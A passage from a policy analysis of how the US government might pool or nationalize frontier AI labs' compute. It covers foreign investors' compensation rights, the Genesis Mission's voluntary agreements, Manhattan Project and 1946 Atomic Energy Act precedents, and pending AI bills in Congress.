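| Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Canada | Anthropic | Not disclosed | No |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Yes |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | Anthropic | $100 million invested in 2023 | Yes |
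| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | SpaceX | Not disclosed | Yes |

At OpenAI's November valuation, SoftBank's 13% stake would be worth about $160 billion. But none of these investors could block a merger alone, because none controls a lab.

If the government took a lab, its foreign investors could all ask for compensation under American law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that the Fifth Amendment protects citizens of friendly countries, in a case about ships that a Russian company had under contract when the government requisitioned them in 1917. But foreigners can sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if their own country lets Americans sue its government in its courts.

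An investment treaty can also let a foreign investor use investor-state arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides whether a government owes the investor money. US trade agreements with Singapore, South Korea and Oman allow this. A shareholder can claim for its own losses even if the company's board refuses to sue, which would avoid the obstacle that defeated AIG's shareholder. But the tribunal can award only money or the return of property, cases usually take years, and the United States had never lost one as of the end of 2025.

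These agreements also have exceptions for national security, and the one in the agreement with South Korea is unusually strict because the tribunal has to find that the exception applies if Washington invokes it in an arbitration. A president who seized Anthropic to win a race with China would invoke it, so SK Telecom would probably do better in an American court.

SoftBank's position is weaker than its size suggests. Japan's 1953 treaty with the United States requires just compensation for seized property, but only the Japanese government can enforce it, by taking the case to the International Court of Justice. The United States brought such a case against Italy after the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an American-owned electronics factory in 1968. The court ruled for Italy in 1989, 21 years after the seizure. Japan would also have to decide whether a case was worth a quarrel with its main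 military ally.

Canadian investors lost most of their right to arbitration against the United States when a transition period under the new North American trade agreement ended in 2023. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have only framework agreements for trade talks with Washington, so their funds would depend on American courts and their governments' influence. That influence could protect the funds better than a treaty would. For example, if a president wanted the Abu Dhabi data centre, Sheikh Tahnoon could ask for better terms for MGX in the same negotiation.

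### Foreign money after a seizure

The labs need foreign investors for their next data centres as well as the existing ones. The Brookings paper notes that Gulf funds have invested in AI infrastructure because several developers rely on private capital. A seizure would give these funds a reason to charge more for their capital, even if the government paid the full market price, because they bought shares hoping for enormous gains and would lose the chance of getting them.

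Suppose investors saw a 10% chance each year of a seizure in which they received a third less than they thought their shares were worth. They would want an extra return of about 3.3 percentage points a year, or $3.3 billion on every $100 billion invested. The 10% and the one-third are guesses, but a premium of that size would make funding more expensive without cutting it off.

Some investors might welcome consolidation. SoftBank would gain if OpenAI received its rivals' chips, and MGX's shares in the favoured lab could offset its losses on the others. Investors' reactions would depend heavily on whether the government let them keep their shares or bought them out.

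Foreign compute and capital don't give anyone abroad a veto over a merger of the American labs. They would mainly make the merger more expensive for the president and exclude perhaps a tenth of the chips. During a five-month crash programme, he could ignore most of the damage to future funding. If superintelligence took several more years, the merged lab would have to ask the same investors to fund its next data centres, and the government might have to replace any money they withheld.

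## The Genesis Mission and cooperation by agreement

The government also gets resources from rival AI companies by asking for them. Its biggest joint programme with them is the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories use AI to speed up scientific research. Four of the five frontier labs have joined. The mission is the closest existing thing to compute pooling, but the labs contribute only a tiny part of their compute and don't share chips, code or model weights with one another through it.

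### An order that compels no company

President Trump launched the mission on November 24, 2025, with an executive order printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He told the Energy Secretary to build a shared platform from the department's supercomputers, cloud services and federal scientific data. The secretary had 90 days to identify the computing available, including any from industry partners, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version. The order compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't invoke the DPA, depends on money from Congress and gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

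Twenty-four organisations signed memoranda of understanding at a White House meeting on December 18, 24 days after the order (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). The list in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and the main cloud companies, but not Meta.

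The memoranda were easy to sign because they committed the companies to very little. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), the company's memorandum sets up a way to share information and leaves projects to later agreements. Anthropic offered access to Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for the department's scientists.

The money came later, on July 22, 2026, when the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and the first 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts the competition behind those projects at $293 million, or about $1 million each, so most of the $5 billion must be for other parts of the mission. Even this cooperative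 programme has met some resistance. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission.

### What the companies share

By July the companies and other partners had pledged more than $800 million of support, including computing credits, access to models, cloud services and expertise, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Microsoft pledged $60 million of this, including $40 million in credits for researchers to spend over three years (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

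On October 8, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*. At $2.74 an hour per chip, the whole sum would rent 100,000 H100s for a year:

$2.4 billion / ($2.74 × 8,760 hours) = about 100,000 chips

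Nvidia is spreading its share of the pledge over five years. If the others did the same, the pledge would cover about 20,000 chips at a time, roughly 1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Anthropic's $150 million is less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter.

Constantin also points out that credits don't guarantee computing capacity. The companies sell the same machine time to paying customers, and nobody has explained how they will set any aside for scientists. In an emergency, credit holders might still have to wait for chips.

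The government contributes its scientific data, its laboratories and time on its supercomputers. The AI labs keep their training clusters and research secrets, and the order told the Energy Secretary to write rules protecting trade secrets. Model weights are a partial exception, because OpenAI's models run on Venado at Los Alamos and a copy of their weights is presumably inside a government site. But the government's scientists use the models there, and OpenAI's competitors don't get to study them.

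### The national laboratories' machines

The Energy Department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but they are small by the standards of a frontier lab. The table converts their chips into H100-equivalents using peak speeds for the 16-bit calculations common in AI, so the figures are rough.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia | 3,000 |
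| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 38,000 AMD | 15,000 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 44,500 AMD | 44,000 |
| Aurora | Argonne | 64,000 Intel | 54,000 |
| Equinox, announced in 2025 | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia | 23,000 |
| Solstice, announced in 2025 | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | 230,000 |

The first four machines together have about 7% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Equinox and Solstice would raise that to 21%. If OpenAI's compute has quadrupled again this year, all six would have only about 5% as much. Many of the machines are also needed for other work, such as simulating nuclear weapons on El Capitan. A president who wanted a national superintelligence project would therefore still need the companies' chips.

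The newest machines are a better model for pooling than the credits. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists a partnership with AMD for Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge, and partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia for two others, Equinox and Solstice. In these partnerships, the department provides the site, and the companies supply the machines and much of the capital. Both sides use the computing power, and no frontier lab has to give up chips it already has.

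Cooperation by agreement isn't fast, though. AMD announced the Lux supercomputer in October 2025 and planned to deploy it in early 2026, but it opened in November 2026, almost 13 months after the announcement (Amir, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026). Los Alamos is also planning two Nvidia-powered machines, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

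### Other agreements in 2026

Other parts of the government have made their own arrangements with the labs, mostly to test or use their models.

| Arrangement | Date | Parties | Legal force | Time to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Spring | Commerce Department with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic | Cooperation agreements, probably not binding | Unclear |
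| Classified deployment | May 1 | Pentagon with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection | Agreements to supply AI | Under four months after Hegseth's January memorandum |
| Model review framework | August 4 | White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Voluntary | Two months after Trump's June order |
| Industry accord | September 29 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
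| Super Intelligence Force | By October 4 | Senior officials | A group inside the government | Within five days of the accord |

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models before and after their release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were new, while OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

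The Pentagon's agreements put AI on networks that hold classified information. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to provide resources for the work. Anthropic, which was then fighting its supply-chain designation, was not among them. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid depending on any single AI supplier, which is nearly the opposite of choosing a national champion.

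The August framework goes furthest towards government control of a model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies can hand over a closed model for up to 30 days before release. The government would reportedly keep it in a high-security environment and limit access even for the company's own employees. That could seriously hinder a lab that uses its unreleased models for research. But the framework is voluntary, and the White House doesn't plan to publish it. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

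On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The requirements of the industry accord of the same date are unclear, so it would be unwise to treat it as a promise to share chips or research. Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. A group this senior could coordinate a national project, but taking a company's chips would still require a statute.

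The arrangements also cover different companies. Meta is missing from the Genesis memoranda, the testing agreements and the Pentagon's list, and Anthropic is missing from the Pentagon's list. A pooling plan built on any of the three would have to add at least one more frontier lab.

### From credits to partial pooling

The government could extend these arrangements without merging the labs. The simplest extension would be reserved capacity, where each company agrees in advance to make a fixed share of its chips available in a crisis, much as shipping companies already promise part of their fleets to the military. The companies would keep using the chips until the government called for them.

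Suppose OpenAI led the national project and its four main American rivals had each reserved 10% of their compute. OpenAI would receive about 440,000 H100-equivalents, based on the end-of-2025 figures. Using the same formula as for the transfer in *AI 2027*:

*t* = ln(2.18 / 1.74) / ln(4) = 0.16 years, or about two months

Reserving 30% would gain almost five months, compared with eight for the 60% transfer in the scenario. Renting the 10% for five months would cost about $4.4 billion at October's H100 price. The rivals could keep most of their products running, so they would have less reason to sue.

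A crisis clause in cloud contracts would make such a promise easier to carry out. It would state who can declare the crisis, how many chips the cloud company must move, how long the project can keep them and what the government pays. The lab renting the chips would accept in advance that it might lose some of them, and lenders could plan for that possibility.

Many of the labs' existing contracts run for years, so the cloud companies would have to renegotiate them or add the clause to new ones. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI companies and found that they prefer flexible contracts that they can negotiate and sign quickly. Officials would probably do better to bargain over the price and size of a reserve than to impose one standard clause.

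The government could also prepare a shared secure site. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for possible private data centres, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory. At a shared site, each lab could keep its weights in a separate locked section while sharing guards, power and fast network links. Building it in advance would avoid some of the delay that OpenAI faced at Los Alamos. But the site would be an especially valuable target for spies, and a lab might be reluctant to keep its best model beside a competitor's.

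Joint safety work would require the least trust, because researchers would learn little about how competing labs train their models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. They could do the same with unreleased models under government supervision, ideally with the antitrust defense that the DPA offers for approved voluntary agreements. Researchers from different labs would also learn to work together, which would help if the labs ever merged.

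### Whether agreements make a merger unnecessary

The case for stopping at agreements is that they already give officials much of what they want. The military has frontier models on its classified networks, government scientists can use the labs' tools, and officials can examine new models before their public release. Officials secured this access in weeks or months, without a fight over shareholders' rights or a mass resignation by researchers. The arrangements have also survived a serious dispute. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, but the company still pledged $150 million to the Genesis Mission in October.

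I find this convincing if the government mainly wants access and oversight. I find it much less convincing if the government wants one project to get ahead of China, because no existing agreement gives the leading lab its rivals' compute. Reserved capacity could provide some of that compute, but only if the companies kept their promises.

The labs would have the strongest reason to withdraw from an agreement when the government most needed their cooperation. A lab that believed it was months from superintelligence would value its chips far above their market rent. If it had signed only a memorandum, it could stop cooperating. A binding contract would help, but courts usually award money for a breach, and such a lab might be willing to pay.

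Supporters of cooperation can answer that "voluntary" understates the pressure on the companies. The companies know that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models within hours in June, and a lab that withdrew could expect similar treatment. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, calls the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, withdrawing is harder than the voluntary terms suggest. But cooperation would then rest partly on the threat of compulsion, and the government would need legal powers it could use if a company refused to cooperate.

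The government could reduce the problem by signing its reserve contracts with cloud companies that don't have their own frontier lab. Oracle or CoreWeave would get paid whoever used the chips, so either company would have less reason to break the agreement than a competing lab would. This would work less well for Google, which owns both a frontier lab and the data centres it uses.

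## The Manhattan Project, the Atomic Energy Act and today's bills

The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a national superintelligence project, also ran mainly on contracts. The Army paid companies to build an industry that didn't exist yet, so there were no rival bomb makers to merge. Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. By then the government owned almost everything the new law covered.

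### An industry built by contract

In early 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials so physicists at Columbia University could study uranium. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, put Leslie Groves in charge the next month and tested the first bomb in July 1945. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $30–35 billion in today's money. Anthropic raised about three times as much in its November share sale. Around nine-tenths of the project's spending went on the plants that made the bombs' uranium and plutonium.

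Groves gave his contractors separate jobs. In December 1942 the chemical company DuPont agreed to build and run the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War, so it asked only for its costs and a fee of one dollar. Its first reactor there started up in September 1944. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran separate plants that enriched uranium by different methods, and Groves kept most workers ignorant of everything outside their own task. A president who pooled the AI labs would have to do nearly the opposite and get competitors to share the machines and methods they had developed to compete with one another.

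Groves used compulsion mostly to get supplies and land. Two days after his appointment, he got authority to give his purchases the country's highest priority rating, much as the Pentagon can now place rated orders under the Defense Production Act. The Army also condemned about 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge, and some families had only weeks to leave. The only clear nationalization of a company was in Canada, where the government expropriated the uranium producer Eldorado in 1944.

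The Los Alamos laboratory is the closest parallel to merging research teams. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, gathered scientists from many universities and at first agreed that they would become Army officers. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian, under a contract with the University of California. Even during a world war, the government had to bargain with the people it needed most. The scientists were also easier to bring together than AI researchers would be, since none of them owned shares in a competing laboratory.

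Congress paid for most of the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for, because officials hid it in the Army's budget and waited until 1944 to brief a few congressional leaders. Parts of the intelligence budget are still secret, so officials might manage to rent some chips quietly, but they couldn't hide the seizure of a publicly traded company.

### Ten months of argument over military control

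War Department lawyers had drafted an atomic energy bill before the bombing of Hiroshima. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3, 1945. The May–Johnson bill would have set up a part-time commission, allowed serving military officers to hold its top posts and imposed long prison sentences for security breaches. May's committee initially held one day of hearings.

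Many of the scientists who had built the bomb feared that the Army would control their research, and they lobbied against the bill. Senators couldn't agree on which committee should handle the subject, so they created a special one under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut. In December he introduced a bill for a full-time civilian commission.

Supporters of military control gained ground in February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board to watch over the commission, and the senators compromised on a liaison committee that could object to the commission's decisions. The Senate passed the bill on June 1, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 on July 20, and President Truman signed it on August 1. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and laboratories at the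 start of 1947.

Both bills gave the government a monopoly, so Congress spent most of those ten months arguing over who would run it. Congress could easily have the same argument about AI. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and Trump's new Super Intelligence Force would all have a claim to lead a national project, and the labs' researchers would have strong views about which of the three they would work for.

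### What the 1946 Act took

The Atomic Energy Act transferred all fissionable material in the country to the commission, along with nearly all the plants capable of producing it. Private companies could still mine uranium but needed a licence to sell the ore. The Act also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules went further than ordinary classification. They covered "restricted data" on weapons and fissionable material no matter who had produced it, so a private scientist could break the law by publishing his own idea. Anyone who disclosed such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

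Owners could ask the commission for just compensation and sue if its offer was too low. Enrico Fermi and several Italian colleagues received an American patent in 1940 on using slow neutrons, a technique essential for reactors. They settled with the government in 1953 for about $300,000.

Few businesses had much to lose from the Atomic Energy Act. The government had paid for the plants, and the companies that ran them had been paid their costs plus a fee. They could carry on as contractors, and when DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took its place. Some House members attacked the patent section as socialist, but it survived in the final law. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954 and the fuel in 1964.

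A law like this for AI would take private property worth trillions of dollars from shareholders who already have lobbyists and lawyers. The closest match to the 1946 act would be for Congress to declare now that any superintelligence, which the labs haven't built yet, will be a government monopoly. That would be much cheaper than buying the companies, though investors would object that they had paid for the chance to profit from superintelligence.

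### What Congress would have to pass

A president who wanted a national AI project on a secure legal footing would need a law with at least five parts. The table lists the committees that would probably claim jurisdiction over each part.

| What the law must provide | Gap in existing law | Senate committees | House committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to acquire companies, chips or weights | The DPA doesn't transfer ownership | Banking, Armed Services | Financial Services, Armed Services |
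| Money | No existing budget is large enough to buy the labs | Appropriations | Appropriations |
| Antitrust and contract relief | The DPA's defenses fit temporary pooling better than a merger | Judiciary, Banking | Judiciary, Financial Services |
| Secrecy rules | Restricted data covers only nuclear matters | Intelligence, Armed Services | Intelligence, Armed Services |
| An agency to run the project | None has the power to direct a frontier lab | Commerce, Homeland Security | Energy and Commerce, Oversight |

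Secrecy rules might be the hardest part of an AI law to write. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. AI researchers around the world already know a great deal about how frontier models work, so a similar rule for AI would have far fewer secrets to protect. It would also be open to a First Amendment challenge.

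Congressional leaders can bypass the committees, but they normally still need 60 senators to end debate on a bill, even though most bills need only a simple majority to pass. Even when leaders have the 60 votes, opponents can use Senate procedure to delay the bill for several days. Budget reconciliation, a special process for taxes and spending, needs only a simple majority. Congress could use it to fund a project or tax the labs, but Senate rules would probably keep an antitrust exemption or new secrecy laws out of a reconciliation bill.

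The November elections left Democrats with 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and probably 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* From January, a bill from Trump to merge the labs would need the votes of 16 Democrats in the Senate and 42 in the House, even if every Republican supported it.

Democrats would face a higher barrier if they wanted to pass an AI law over Trump's objection. They need four Republican senators to end debate, but overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Democrats could also obstruct a project that Trump ran without them, because a new AI agency would presumably need a Senate-confirmed head. One former Senate staffer told Stevenson that the Senate might consider "none or close to no" nominees over the next two years.

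### Thirteen days or twenty-three months

Congress can legislate quickly when it is frightened. On September 20, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent it a three-page proposal to rescue the banks. The House rejected a longer version nine days later, and share prices plunged. Both chambers then passed a revised bill, which President Bush signed on October 3, less than two weeks after Paulson's request. Congress removed a clause that would have stopped courts from reviewing Paulson's decisions. Paulson had asked for the money to buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, but Congress kept the wording broad enough for him to buy shares in the banks instead.

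The TikTok law also passed quickly. Its sponsors introduced it on March 5, 2024, and the House approved it eight days later by 352 to 65. Its supporters got a revised version through the Senate by attaching it to a foreign aid package, and President Biden signed it on April 24. The delay came afterwards, because ByteDance was reluctant to sell.

| Law | Proposal to signature | Signature to result | Total |
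|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 10 months | 5 months, until the commission took over | 15 months |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 13 days | 10 days, until nine banks agreed to take money | 23 days |
| TikTok law, 2024 | 50 days | 21 months, until the joint venture took over | Nearly 23 months |

A law to merge the labs might pass in a panic like the one in 2008, but the owners would probably be as unwilling as ByteDance. The TikTok figure overstates the likely delay, because Trump chose not to enforce the law for a year. The law originally gave ByteDance 270 days and sent all challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court ruled two days before the deadline.

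The 13 days from 2008 plus a 270-day deadline come to a little over nine months. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only eight months after the White House first draws up a plan for the rivals' data centres. Congress could save most of the nine months by letting the government take possession at once and settle the price later, as it did with the railroads. So a new law could be fast enough if it allowed immediate seizure, but that version is also the most likely to lose votes.

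### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most prominent official call for a national project. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for AI supplies. This is fairly close to what Groves did, and it doesn't involve merging any companies.

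Two years later Congress hasn't created the programme, though the Genesis Mission used the same comparison. Trump might like the idea. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the incoming majority has different priorities. A letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to promote competition and open-source AI, and to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. This Congress or the next could probably pass funding for more government supercomputers. A crash programme built around one company looks much less likely unless something frightens both parties.

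### A bill that mentions nationalization

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to test any AI system trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a system unless they complied. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

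If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the programme must develop options for overseeing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This is the bill's only mention of nationalization, and it gives the government no power to take over a company. The Energy Secretary would send Congress a broader plan for overseeing AI within 360 days, and Congress would then need to pass another law.

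The bill would help a later consolidation in more practical ways. It would give officials a legal way to get the labs' weights, though giving one lab's weights to a competitor would still raise the compensation problem. The Secretary's plan would also have to propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud use. A government planning to pool chips would want to know exactly where they are and who is using them, which even specialists can now only estimate.

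The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* found the same phrase about nationalization in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and read it as early contingency planning rather than immediate policy. That seems right, because lawmakers who wanted a takeover soon would have written the powers into the bill instead of asking for a list of options.

In June the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it had been since it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In September the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson was unwilling to act before the elections, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. If the bill hasn't passed when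 the current Congress ends on January 3, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Mandatory testing has better prospects than anything else discussed here. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat and its likely next chair, favors a federal role in testing (Roll Call 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader, wants independent evaluations of the leading companies and a joint committee on AI (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). But Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). A testing bill could plausibly win four Republican votes in the Senate. Winning 11 would be much harder, and the line about nationalization would be easy to give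 up in the negotiations.

### Sanders's public fund

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the largest AI companies would transfer the most property. The government would collect the shares through a one-time tax and put them in a fund under an independent commission (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to make payments to Americans. That would require the companies to be worth about $14 trillion in total, so the tax must reach far beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

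Calling the transfer a tax might help defend it against the charge of confiscation, because the government doesn't normally owe compensation for taxes. But opponents could call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

Even if the plan survived, it wouldn't merge the labs, and owning half of the ordinary stock wouldn't give the government control of OpenAI or Anthropic. But the fund would own large stakes in several competitors, and a future government could use those stakes to press for a merger.

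Sanders released the text in June, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described its plans for dividends and housing. Neither chamber has passed it. As a tax, it might qualify for reconciliation next year, which would remove the need for Republican votes in the Senate. Trump has also talked about taking stakes in AI companies, but he would be very unlikely to sign a 50% levy, and moderate Democrats might stop the bill before it reached him. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) quotes one of those moderates, Representative Scott Peters, calling the party's AI discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact".

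### A ban, and powers to stop a model

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, would forbid any person or entity from developing superintelligence, the thing a national project is supposed to build. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

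If the ban became law, a president who started a superintelligence project anyway would be defying Congress, and under Jackson's *Youngstown* framework that is when presidential power is weakest. But the new department would monitor every frontier model and decide which ones companies could release. If a later Congress repealed the ban, the government would still have an agency that knew the labs well and could control them, which it lacked when the scenarios were written.

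The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. It hasn't passed either chamber. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, and Democratic control should at least make hearings easier to get. But a veto-proof majority is very hard to imagine while Trump describes AI as a race America must win.

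Other bills would let officials stop particular models without banning a whole class. A House bill from July would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Neither proposal has become law.

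Powers like these could make consolidation more likely than Sanders's ban would. A permanent power to block releases would give officials the kind of leverage over every lab that the June export order gave them over Anthropic. A president could then offer to permit a model's release in return for a share of the lab's chips. Congress would have approved the power for safety, so the lab could argue in court that the president was misusing it, but the lab would lose revenue while it waited for a ruling.
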